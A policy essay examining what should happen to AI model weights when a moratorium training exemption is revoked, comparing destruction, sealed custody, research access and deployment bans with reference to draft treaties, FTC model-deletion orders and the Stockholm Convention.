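# What to do with AI model weights when a training exemption is revoked: destruction, sealed custody, research-only access or a deployment ban

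## What is left when a training exemption ends

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists of a fairly small amount of code and a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the slow, expensive computation that sets those numbers. The result is a set of files, and anyone with those files and the code can run the model for a small fraction of what the training cost.

Some researchers want governments to agree on a moratorium on frontier training, which would ban training any model with more than a stated amount of computation, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). No such moratorium exists. If one did, it would probably have exceptions, since a flat ban would also stop training that almost everyone wants, such as training for medicine. An exception would most naturally be an exemption that permits one named training run. If an exemption ends after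 the run has produced a model, somebody has to decide what to do with the weights.

The authority in charge could order the developer to erase every copy of the weights. It could also have a third party keep them sealed, let only approved researchers work on them, or leave them with the developer and forbid deployment. The choice depends partly on how cheaply a developer can retrain a deleted model, whether anyone can prove that no copy survives, and what developers will do once they know the rule.

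### How an exemption begins and ends

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a detailed draft treaty that shows how limits on training could work. It has fifteen articles with commentary and comes from members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Under Article IV, member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which is any further training of a model after its first, general training.

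The fourth paragraph of that article in the MIRI paper allows exemptions, called carveouts. The Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff, may authorise them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and whatever else its Director-General deems safe, and they may include runs above 10^24 FLOP. The Executive Council can veto any carveout. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can block a decision alone. Article IV of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead requires the council to approve a carveout by a two-thirds vote.

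Before a run starts, the state reports the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and they check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the Technical Body may request checkpoints (copies of the weights saved part-way through) and the final model. If monitoring reveals worrisome abilities or behaviour, the Technical Body can order a pause until it thinks the run is safe to continue. These steps apply to every run above 10^22 FLOP, so they presumably also apply to an exempted run above 10^24.

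The draft sets no term or computing budget for a training exemption, and no procedure for withdrawing one. A working system would need both the limits and the procedure.

An exemption lapses when its term or budget runs out, without any finding of fault. The developer knew the limit from the first day, the model may well be finished, and the permit itself could have specified what would happen to the weights. Revocation is the withdrawal of an exemption before its term ends. The authority may revoke an exemption because the developer broke the rules, for example by using undeclared chips or an unapproved technique, or because of a danger that nobody knew of when it granted the permit. A developer can break the rules while training a harmless model, or follow them all and still produce a model that is good at designing pathogens. A breach is therefore a complaint against the developer, and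 the weights themselves are the problem only when a danger has been discovered.

### An example run

Suppose the authority permits a training run of 5×10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in the MIRI draft, and revokes the permission after the developer has used 3×10^24. By then the developer has saved 40 checkpoints. The model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, so one copy of the weights takes up 1 terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

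The example run is invented, but real models have been trained at a similar scale. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. The example run stops at roughly the first figure and would have finished at about the second.

As for the cost, assume that each chip delivers 4×10^14 FLOP per second. The peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, is 9.9×10^14 by the MIRI draft's own definition, so the assumption is that the developer gets about 40% of the peak. Then:

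3×10^24 FLOP ÷ 4×10^14 FLOP per second = 7.5×10^9 chip-seconds, or about 2.1 million chip-hours

A training run of 3×10^24 FLOP that takes 2.1 million chip-hours would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It would take about 87 days on a thousand chips and less than nine days on ten thousand. A run 100 times larger, which had used 3×10^26 FLOP when the exemption was revoked, would have cost about $420 million. These figures cover chip rental for the run itself and exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

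### What is on the disks

The latest weights are the obvious item left. In the example, they are from a model that has had 60% of its planned training. An unfinished model still runs, but it is worse than the finished one would have been.

If the developer spaced its 40 checkpoints evenly, it saved one every 7.5×10^22 FLOP, which is about 52,000 chip-hours or $104,000 of computing. The developer could therefore recreate the final model for roughly $104,000, compared with the $4.2 million it had spent, if an order to delete "the model" left the next-to-last checkpoint in place. The first 13 checkpoints had each received less than 10^24 FLOP of training in total, so the developer could have made them with ordinary approval and no exemption. A rule about the weights has to specify whether it covers those too.

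Resume data is what the training program needs to continue from a checkpoint exactly where it left off. Most of it consists of running averages that determine how far each weight moves at the next step. The rest is bookkeeping, such as the program's place in the dataset. Resume data can take up more space than the weights. Training programs commonly store two averages per parameter at four bytes each, which would add 8 terabytes to each checkpoint in the example. This data is very useful to someone who wants to finish the training, but it isn't needed to run the model.

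The training code, the dataset and the logs contain no weights, but a developer that keeps all three can repeat the run if it can find the chips. An inspector would start with the logs to find out how many copies of a checkpoint ever existed and which machines they went to, so an order to wipe everything would destroy that evidence.

The last category is derivative models, which remain even if the original model is erased. A developer can make one by training the original weights further, merging them with another model's weights, or compressing them. It can also use distillation, which trains a separate model on the original's outputs and passes on some of its abilities without copying the weights. If the developer had let customers use an early version before the revocation, some derivatives may belong to people it doesn't know about.

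### The four options

In the table, "weights" includes the checkpoints.

| Option | Who holds the weights | Who may run them | Can the authority reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction: erasure of every known copy, backups included | Nobody | Nobody | No; getting the model back means training it again |
| Sealed custody, also called escrow | A third party | Nobody, until stated conditions hold | Yes; the custodian can release the weights, or erase them |
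| Research-only access | The operator of a controlled facility | Approved people, for stated purposes | Yes; the authority can widen the access or end it |
| Deployment ban | The developer | The developer's own staff or, in the strict form, nobody | Yes; lifting the ban takes one decision |

The last column covers only what an authority can undo by changing its mind. If the weights leak from a custodian, a laboratory or the developer, no decision can recover them. Destruction is final only if the search found every copy, which is hard to prove.

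An authority can use these options in sequence. It can ban deployment today, move the weights into custody next month and erase them next year. Erasure cannot be undone, which is some reason to begin with the milder steps, provided that nothing leaks in the meantime. The authority can also treat the items differently, for instance by sealing the weights, erasing the resume data and keeping the logs.

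### The MIRI draft and the weights

The articles of the MIRI draft contain no rule for the weights of a training run that loses its permission, so the draft does not prescribe any of the four options for the example run.

Under Article I, states undertake not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and not to permit activities that materially advance towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which the example model presumably could not do. Under the same article, development that breaks the limits in Article IV without the Technical Body's authorisation is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. The developer in the example had authorisation for all 3×10^24 FLOP, so this presumption does not apply unless revocation is retroactive.

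Article VIII restricts research, such as work on better training methods or more efficient AI chips. It might apply to a person who keeps studying the weights, depending on the study, but it does not cover the weights themselves. Article IX requires each state to set up secure infrastructure for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries", but these are research findings, so it does not cover weights either. Appendix C sketches a staged route to the full treaty and mentions model weights only to exclude them from the yearly confidential disclosures that the United States and China would exchange.

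The provisions on halted runs come closer to covering this. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. A pause order works in much the same way. A run can resume only from a saved state, so both provisions depend on someone, evidently the developer, keeping the checkpoints. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the training facility. The Technical Body can request checkpoints for monitoring and test models at its own facilities, but under the draft a "model owner" still decides whether other states get access. The draft has no rule on what the Technical Body should do with its copies once the permission ends.

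So by default the weights stay where they are. This is weaker than a deployment ban, since nothing in Article IV stops the developer from running the model. The developer can also adapt the model a little, because the draft counts fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as a training run, and training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. At the example's prices, 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000.

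The agreement treats hardware much more strictly. Under Article V.7, a broken or surplus AI chip counts as a working chip until the Technical Body has arranged certification of its destruction. The owner must destroy it under supervision, by an approved method, and file a destruction certificate. Nobody may salvage the parts without permission. If the Executive Council finds that a state has violated the agreement, Article XI.3 allows it to impose extra monitoring or restrictions on AI activities, require the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, and recommend "Protective Actions", which under Article XII can go as far as military strikes on AI hardware. The power to impose restrictions is broad, and the council could perhaps use it to order a deployment ban or have a third party seal the weights, but only after finding a violation. The lapse of an exemption is not a violation, and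 neither is the discovery of a danger in a run that kept to its permit.

Article XV.3, on withdrawal, is the closest the draft comes to a rule on existing models. A state that wants to leave must spend twelve months helping the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems, including systems above the thresholds. "Unable to deploy" seems to cover models that already exist. But the required steps are again physical ones, in which the state gives up its chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI means artificial superintelligence) or makes them permanently inoperable. Weights might count as such an asset, but the only example in the text is chipmaking equipment.

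A model is useless without chips to run it on, but the draft's chip controls would not be enough to control the example model's weights. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, slightly more than the model's 1 terabyte.

Scher and colleagues more or less explain the gap. They want the world to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because after that a treaty has to control running models as well as training them, which takes more invasive measures. They also count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them probably with openly released weights, and they think people can't feasibly be prevented from using those. That is reasonable for models older than the treaty, but much less persuasive for an exempted run. A known developer carries out that run at a known site with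 inspectors present, so the resulting weights should be the easiest to control.

### A draft that bans possession

An older and shorter draft is stricter. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP. (Miotti counts 32-bit operations and the MIRI draft counts 16-bit ones, so the two limits are not quite the same.) Because the ban covers possession, it would be illegal for anyone to hold the latest weights of the example run.

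Taken strictly, the rule excludes three of the four options. A custodian, a research facility and a developer under a deployment ban would all possess the weights, and handing the files to a custodian would also be a transfer. Only destruction is left, although the articles on the states' obligations neither require deletion nor provide a procedure for it. They do leave one opening for possession, because Miotti also wanted an international agency to research highly powerful AI systems in order to learn how to control them, and it is hard to see how the agency could do that without possessing any.

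Miotti's compute-cap treaty has a rule for the weights, but it does not say how an exemption would end because it has no exemptions. The MIRI draft has exemptions but no rule for the weights. Two drafts are too few to support a claim about treaty drafting in general.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for something like a licensing rule for training. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he moved for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval. His other requests concern ChatGPT as a product. They would require OpenAI to stop offering it to minors in Florida, collecting data from children under 13 without written notice, misrepresenting its safety, and letting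 it prolong conversations to hold users' attention.

The motion was filed on 28 September in a lawsuit that the state began in June. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported earlier that month that a federal judge had returned the case to the state's courts. OpenAI responded to the motion that, the Friday before, it had announced a pause in training its most capable models, and that it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

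The coverage that followed reports no ruling on Florida's request. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* described the judge's decision as the next step. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a later article on the state's campaign against technology companies, mentions the request but no decision.

Uthmeier in effect asked for a training moratorium on a single company, with exemptions for training that a third party approves. His request about minors is a partial deployment ban. None of the orders that WLRN lists concerns weights OpenAI already has, although American regulators can use model deletion orders for such weights. If the court granted the listed requests during a training run, OpenAI would have to stop the run but could keep every file.

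## The case for destroying the weights

Every option except destruction leaves somebody guarding the weights for as long as the moratorium lasts. The argument for erasing them instead goes like this:

1. The model should not exist. The moratorium forbids training at this scale, and only the exemption made this model permissible.
2. As long as the weights exist, a thief can steal them, whoever holds them can misuse them, and a government can keep them for the day it abandons the agreement.
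3. Nobody should profit from breaking the rules.
4. Therefore the developer should erase every copy.

The first premise needs more support than it seems to, because a ban on training a model does not by itself ban possessing one. Miotti's draft forbids possession, so under that treaty the premise restates the law. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids the training run but not keeping the weights. A developer under that treaty could fairly reply that it made the model legally and that nobody has outlawed it since. Anyone who wants the weights destroyed must also argue that a model made under an exemption should not be kept once the exemption is revoked. That is a policy choice, though not an odd one, and international law on toxic chemicals already contains something similar.

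The second premise is true of any copy, including a custodian's. In the example, a government that kept the weights and the resume data could leave the agreement with 60% of the planned training already done. The size of that head start depends on how much it would cost to retrain from scratch. The risk also depends on what the model can do, since theft is a commercial loss if the model reads X-rays but could be a catastrophe if it designs pathogens.

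The third premise applies only after a breach. If the exemption expired, or if inspectors found an unforeseen danger, there is no wrongful profit to take away, and the argument has to rest on the other two premises.

### The FTC's model deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has ordered companies to erase models since 2019, for reasons close to the third premise. Lawyers often call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer give up the gains from the wrong. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, drew this comparison in remarks quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). She argued that the FTC routinely recovers money from companies that market a product deceptively and could apply the same principle to companies that collect data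 unlawfully.

The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC accused the company of falsely telling users that it collected nothing that could identify them. The company then trained algorithms on their data to target political and commercial advertisements. In its complaint, the FTC (2019) traced the idea to academic research in which the pages people "liked" on Facebook predicted their personalities. *The Deletion Remedy*, a law review article by Wilf-Townsend (2025), gives the fullest account of this case and later ones.

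The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", derived from it "in whole or in part". It also permanently barred the company from using, selling or benefiting from the data or anything derived from it. The order took effect 60 days after service. The company then had ten days to erase everything and give the FTC a sworn list, with contact details, of the people it had shared the data with. It had to submit a sworn statement of compliance within 30 days of the effective date. The company could keep material for as long as a government agency requested it or another legal duty required it. The FTC could inspect and copy files and equipment, and demand the passwords.

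Nobody fought this order. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, and the FTC noted in its opinion that the company never answered the complaint. The law firm Skadden (2021) counted the next order, against the photo-storage company Everalbum, as the FTC's first requirement to delete AI models. Five of the orders in Wilf-Townsend's survey show how the remedy developed:

| Year | Company | What the FTC alleged | What had to go, besides the data |
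|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Deceptive collection of Facebook users' data | Algorithms or equations that came from the data, in whole or in part |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Misleading users about face recognition and about the deletion of their photos | Models developed in whole or in part with the data |
| 2022 | WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | Unlawful collection of children's data through a weight-loss app | Much the same as for Everalbum |
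| 2023 | Ring, a camera maker | Unlawful treatment of customers' video recordings | Models developed from reviewing and annotating the videos, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| 2024 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Use of a biased face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals | Models derived in whole or in part from the customers' photos and videos |

The latest orders in the survey, against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, date from January 2025. Even in those years, the FTC did not always order companies to destroy their models. In 2023 it charged Amazon with unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings and training its Alexa models on them, but it let Amazon keep the models.

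The agency has since become less favourable to the remedy. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that people could use to write fake product reviews. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the agency cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which agencies roll back decisions that unduly burden AI innovation. The Rytr order banned a service and did not affect any model. But Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, explains that the FTC objected to keeping any order that was not based on a violation. That reasoning would also rule out deletion where nobody broke the law.

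On 30 March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that the agency might stop using them. The same day, the FTC filed a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Bloomberg Law's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reported that the settlement bans the site from misrepresenting how it handles personal data.

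Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, the company told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the 3 million photos, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long it had used them.

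These cases show that a regulator can demand that a model be erased by a set date. It is less clear whether a court would uphold the demand. The FTC has relied almost entirely on settlements in this area, and when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no statute dealt with model deletion and no court had ruled on it.

In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its main injunction power to recover money from wrongdoers. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed Wilf-Townsend's article for the law site Jotwell, suspects that commissioners were developing model deletion as a replacement for the tools they had lost. A moratorium authority could have the power to fine developers from the start, and would then have less need for deletion as a penalty. But Wilf-Townsend points out that a company that pays a fine for a past violation and keeps the model will probably go on using it.

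### A destruction order for the example run

If the authority revoked the exemption for a breach and followed the Cambridge Analytica pattern, it would first halt the training run and freeze the storage so that nobody could remove or alter evidence before inspectors arrived.

The developer would then have ten days to produce an inventory. The 40 checkpoints, with the data needed to resume training from them, take up 360 terabytes, and a complete backup doubles that. The inventory would give each file's location and its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. It would also name everyone who had received the weights or had access to an early version, like the FTC's list of people who had received the Facebook data.

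Some of this material is evidence. If the developer used an unapproved training technique, the code and logs may prove it, and investigators may want to compare the weights from before and after. The developer may also appeal, and a successful appeal would achieve little if the model had already been destroyed. The authority would therefore need an evidence hold, like the FTC's exception for material that an agency wants preserved, to keep a few files sealed before they are destroyed. A careful authority would hold as little as possible. It could keep two checkpoints without their resume data, which come to 2 of the 360 terabytes, and have the rest erased immediately.

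Erasing a file is fairly simple when the developer knows where it is. The developer can overwrite or shred the drive. If it encrypted the files, destroying every copy of the key makes them unreadable at once. The order also has to state whether it covers the code, the dataset and the 13 checkpoints below the 10^24 limit.

Backups are harder to destroy because large companies automatically copy their storage to other sites, where old copies stay until somebody removes them. The FTC excused Ring from deleting models where deletion was technically infeasible. That exception was tolerable for a camera maker, but in the example it would defeat the order, since a single forgotten one-terabyte copy would preserve the whole model. If the developer can't delete just the weights from a backup tape, it can destroy the tape.

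A destruction order would have to define which derivative models it covers. A model made by further training, merging or compression clearly came from the original weights "in whole or in part", and the FTC's wording would probably cover a distilled model too. But it would also cover a stranger's model whose training data happened to include a few pages written by the example model. A workable order would need a narrower definition, perhaps any model trained from the original weights and any model deliberately distilled from the original.

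Some of these derivatives belong to other people. American court orders generally bind only the parties to a case, and Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta would not reach the millions of copies of its openly released LLaMA model that other people hold. The FTC tried to reach further by requiring Rite Aid to tell third parties that had received its data to delete the models they had trained on it. A treaty could do better if member states passed laws requiring every holder of a listed derivative to erase it, but those laws would impose losses on people who had done nothing wrong. In her article on the remedy, Christina Lee objects to deletion partly because it often does little harm to the wrongdoer and hurts innocent companies that built on the model.

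The last step is a certificate, like the one the MIRI draft requires for a destroyed chip. An officer of the developer would swear to the hashes of the erased files, the method, the dates and the copies still under the evidence hold. With weights, though, the certificate could be false even if an inspector watched the erasure of every listed copy, because the inspector might not know about an unlisted one.

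### How much of the model was unlawful?

Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion is sometimes right, but he objects to making it automatic. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a model must be deleted if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. He uses Shakespeare's complete works as an example. They come to about 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so they would be about 0.000009% of the data. If training on them had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would require the deletion of GPT-4, although the model would write code and translate just as well without them. Wilf-Townsend also thinks "disgorgement" is the wrong name for this remedy, because disgorgement properly takes only the profit that the wrong produced.

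He proposes a test instead. A court or agency would first estimate roughly what the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would probably be justified. If not, it would consider how culpable the developer was, since repeated and knowing violations can justify a harsher penalty. It would then weigh the harm of keeping the model against the loss from deleting it, including the loss to outsiders who rely on the model or could use it in science or medicine, and check whether a milder remedy would work.

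Wilf-Townsend compares the hard cases to a building that extends slightly over a neighbour's land. If the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about it, courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land. The milder remedies he considers are output filters, further training, compulsory licence fees and machine unlearning (methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). He concedes that the technical fixes are only partly reliable. Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss several of the alternatives on the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

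Kaminski replies that the first step of the test could undo much of the remedy's benefit. Regulators like deletion partly because nobody has to put a price on the violation, and this test would require them to do so. Wilf-Townsend argues that a rough estimate will usually do, because in most cases the disputed data clearly contributed either nearly everything to the model or very little. Cambridge Analytica's models seem to have owed nearly everything to the Facebook data, and no single novel accounts for much of GPT-4. He admits that the cases in between need more care, such as when a company trains a general model further on a small unlawful dataset.

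Under a moratorium, the wrong is usually the training itself rather than the use of some of the data. Suppose the developer got the exemption by lying about the purpose of the run, and the authority cancels it retroactively. All 3×10^24 FLOP were then unlawful, and so was everything the model gained from them. The model therefore fails the test at the first step, and the objection is not a reason to keep it.

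But an authority shouldn't be able to justify destroying the weights just by calling a cancellation retroactive. If it could cancel an exemption retroactively over a late report, the whole training run would become formally unlawful, even though the late report contributed nothing to the model. Proportionality would then have to limit retroactive cancellation itself to breaches without which the run would not have gone ahead.

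Now suppose that the run was lawful until 2×10^24 FLOP, when the developer switched to an unapproved training technique, so that a third of the computing was unlawful. The authority has an advantage that the FTC lacked, because the developer still has the model as it was before the breach. Nobody can cleanly remove Shakespeare from GPT-4, but the authority could order the developer to erase checkpoints 27 to 40 and keep the first 26. Checkpoint 26 was the last one saved before the breach, at 1.95×10^24 FLOP, and the training up to that point accounts for about $2.7 million of the $4.2 million that the developer spent on computing. The authority could also run the same tests on checkpoints 26 and 40 to see what the unlawful training added. The comparison wouldn't put a price on that training, but it would address much of Kaminski's worry.

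So if the breach is the only complaint, proportionality protects the part of the model that the developer trained under a valid exemption, though a developer that broke the rules knowingly and repeatedly could still lose everything on grounds of culpability. Checkpoint 26 has also had nearly twice the training that the MIRI draft allows without an exemption. Proportionality means that the authority shouldn't take the checkpoint as a punishment, but it doesn't give the developer a right to keep it once the exemption is revoked.

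Lee's article supplies a different analysis for a newly found danger. She argues that the FTC has been using two remedies that work the same way. When it deletes a model because of unlawful data, it takes away the proceeds of a wrong. Deleting a model because it harms people is closer to a product recall, which doesn't require anyone to have done wrong.

If the example model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, the lawful share of its training is therefore irrelevant, and so is the line between checkpoints 26 and 27. The authority would have to test earlier and earlier checkpoints until it found one without the dangerous ability. But recalls range from warning labels and minor repairs to a halt in production. Lee accepts that deletion can be justified where the potential harm is great enough, but thinks that in many cases it won't be.

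### When the exemption simply runs out

The FTC precedents don't help the case for destruction when an exemption lapses without fault, because all of the training was lawful and the developer isn't culpable. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, the model would not be destroyed unless it posed a serious danger.

Better support comes from the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, a 2001 treaty that bans or restricts toxic chemicals that break down very slowly. Countries can register exemptions to keep using a listed chemical for particular purposes. Under Article 4, an exemption normally expires after five years, although the parties can extend it. Under Article 6, a stockpile counts as waste once no exemption or other accepted purpose allows its use. The country must then normally have it destroyed or irreversibly transformed, and may not allow its recycling or reuse. There are exceptions,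 including for stock that may still be exported, for instance to a country that is allowed to use the chemical.

The rule applies regardless of fault. A farmer who bought a pesticide legally in the fourth year of an exemption is treated the same as one who smuggled it in. This supplies the step missing from the first premise, and it comes from a treaty with more than 180 parties.

The analogy is weaker in two ways. Every drum of a listed chemical is dangerous in the same known way, whereas the authority approved the example run because it expected the model to be safe enough. Also, a farmer can use up the pesticide before the deadline, but running a model does not use it up.

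A more important difference is that the chemical becomes waste when its permitted use ends, whereas a training exemption permits only the training and may lapse because the training is finished. If the authority had exempted a run to produce a medical model, and the run ended on schedule and within budget, a rule that turned the weights into waste on that day would destroy the model that the exemption was granted to produce.

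A moratorium that borrowed the Stockholm rule would therefore need two permissions with separate terms. In the example, one could cover training up to 5×10^24 FLOP and the other use of the finished model for five years, with a possible extension. The weights would become waste when the second permission expired, and the developer would know that date before renting any chips.

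## The case for sealed custody by a third party

A destruction order already needs an evidence hold, which keeps a few files under seal while the developer appeals. Sealed custody extends that hold to the whole model, and the authority decides later whether to release or erase it.

The best reason for sealed custody is that the authority may be wrong. Suppose it revokes the exemption for the example run because the logs seem to show an unapproved training technique, and eight months later an appeal tribunal finds that the inspectors misread the logs. A developer that has erased its files must then spend the $4.2 million on computing again, but it can restart the run within days if a custodian has the last checkpoint and its resume data.

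Even if the authority was right to revoke the exemption, it may still need the model. The code and logs record what the developer did, but testing what the model can do requires the weights. If inspectors revoked the exemption because the model seemed good at designing pathogens, the weights are the main evidence for that finding. If the authority erases them, it can't repeat the test when the developer disputes the result, or work out which part of the training produced the ability.

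A moratorium could also last a very long time. Scher and colleagues think theirs might have to stay in force for decades. Nobody knows what people will want from the example model by then, and sealed weights can still be returned to the developer, sent to a research facility or destroyed. The value of that flexibility depends on how much it would cost to train the model again.

If the developer stored the files itself, it would be in charge of evidence that could be used against it. It also has the staff, chips and motive to run the model.

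No one seems to have proposed sealed custody for weights left behind under a moratorium, although a proposal may well exist. The case for it rests on precedents from other fields and on AI proposals that cover part of the idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes the closest of these, model locking. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and only authorised chips could decrypt and run the model. Researchers could still train and test it, but nobody could deploy it outside the approved environment without a key from an oversight body. Much of the sealing would therefore be done before an exemption was revoked. But model locking requires chips with this feature, and it is closer to a deployment ban than to a seal because the developer can keep using the model internally.

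### Sealing the example model

The authority first has to decide what to seal. If the alleged breach began at 2×10^24 FLOP, the tribunal might return everything to the developer or only the model as it was before the breach. The custodian should therefore take checkpoint 26, from before the alleged breach, and checkpoint 40, the final one, both with their resume data. It should also take the code and logs as evidence. The two checkpoints come to 18 terabytes, and the developer can erase the other 342 terabytes of checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) prices a 2-terabyte drive at $90, so the drives for one copy would cost $810, much less than guarding them.

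Before anything leaves the developer's site, inspectors compute a hash of each file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. At one gigabyte per second, hashing one terabyte takes about 17 minutes.

The inspectors then encrypt the files with a single random 32-byte key. Without the key, the 18 terabytes of encrypted files are unreadable. The inspectors also hash the encrypted files so that the custodian can check every year, without decrypting anything, that the drives haven't decayed. The developer erases its own copies of the weights, though proving that it has kept none is as hard as it is under a destruction order.

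Next, they split the key so that no single person can open the files, usually with Shamir's secret sharing. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), a paper about factories that share data, briefly describes the method. The secret becomes the constant term of a random polynomial, and each holder gets one point on the curve. Holders who combine a set number of points can recover the secret, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

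For a three-of-five split, the polynomial has the form f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the key and a and b are random. Take a toy key of 42, with a = 17 and b = 5, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 101:

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x² (mod 101)

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 37 | 89 | 50 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by computing 3×64 − 3×96 + 37 = −59 and adding 101 to get 42. Other groups of three use different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about the key, because each possible key from 0 to 100 fits exactly one curve of this form through their two points. A real split works the same way, with a prime larger than 2^256 in place of 101.

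In a three-of-five split, any three holders can decrypt the files together. Two holders cannot release the model on their own, and the files remain recoverable if two shares are lost. Three holders can also make the files permanently unreadable by destroying their shares. A four-of-five split would make release harder but destruction easier, since any two holders could then make the files unreadable.

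*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses this kind of shared control for AI systems in use. In the simplest version, a computer needs passwords from several people. The paper warns that holders could block the system so often that it becomes useless, but that matters less for a model that is meant to stay unused. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also covers joint control of models, and reports that even the best methods for running a model in encrypted form make it about 100 times slower. A custodian avoids this slowdown because nobody runs the model. The same paper describes giving each party a different part of the weights. Splitting the encryption key instead is safer, because a thief who steals one share of the key gets none of the model.

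The custodian keeps the drives offline, keeps spare copies at other sites, and stores the key shares away from all of them. It logs every visit. Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can change an old entry without detection, and every key-share holder should receive a copy of the log. If the Technical Body requested checkpoints while it monitored the training run, those copies should go into sealed custody too.

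The authority should write down the conditions for release and destruction before it seals anything. For the example model, they might be:

- If the developer wins its appeal, the custodian returns whatever the tribunal orders.
- If the tribunal needs a particular test, the holders open the files for that test at a monitored site, and then seal them again under a new key.
- If the revocation becomes final, the authority has six months to choose between destruction and a renewed seal with a new deadline.

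### What the hash proves

A matching hash shows that the custodian's file is identical to the one the inspectors hashed. Anyone who doubts that the evidence is intact can check this in minutes.

But the hash doesn't show that the file came from the example run. A developer could hand over a weaker model and keep the real one. The best protection is to record the hash of every checkpoint as the developer saves it, before any dispute. Inspectors can also test the sealed model and compare the results with those from monitoring. For stronger proof, they can repeat the training between two checkpoints, which costs about $104,000 in the example. Baker and colleagues discuss this kind of partial re-execution as a way to check a developer's claims about what it trained.

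Repeating the training would probably not produce the same hash. Computers round their results, so the order in which chips add numbers can change the last digits, and a single different bit in the weights produces a completely different hash. Inspectors would have to compare the two sets of weights directly and judge whether they are close enough. The alternative is to make the run exactly repeatable, and Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure.

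The hash also doesn't show whether other copies exist, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. If a developer keeps a duplicate and changes one weight very slightly, the model will work just as well but have a different hash, so a search of the developer's computers for the original hash would miss it.

### Drug stocks, pirated copies and plutonium

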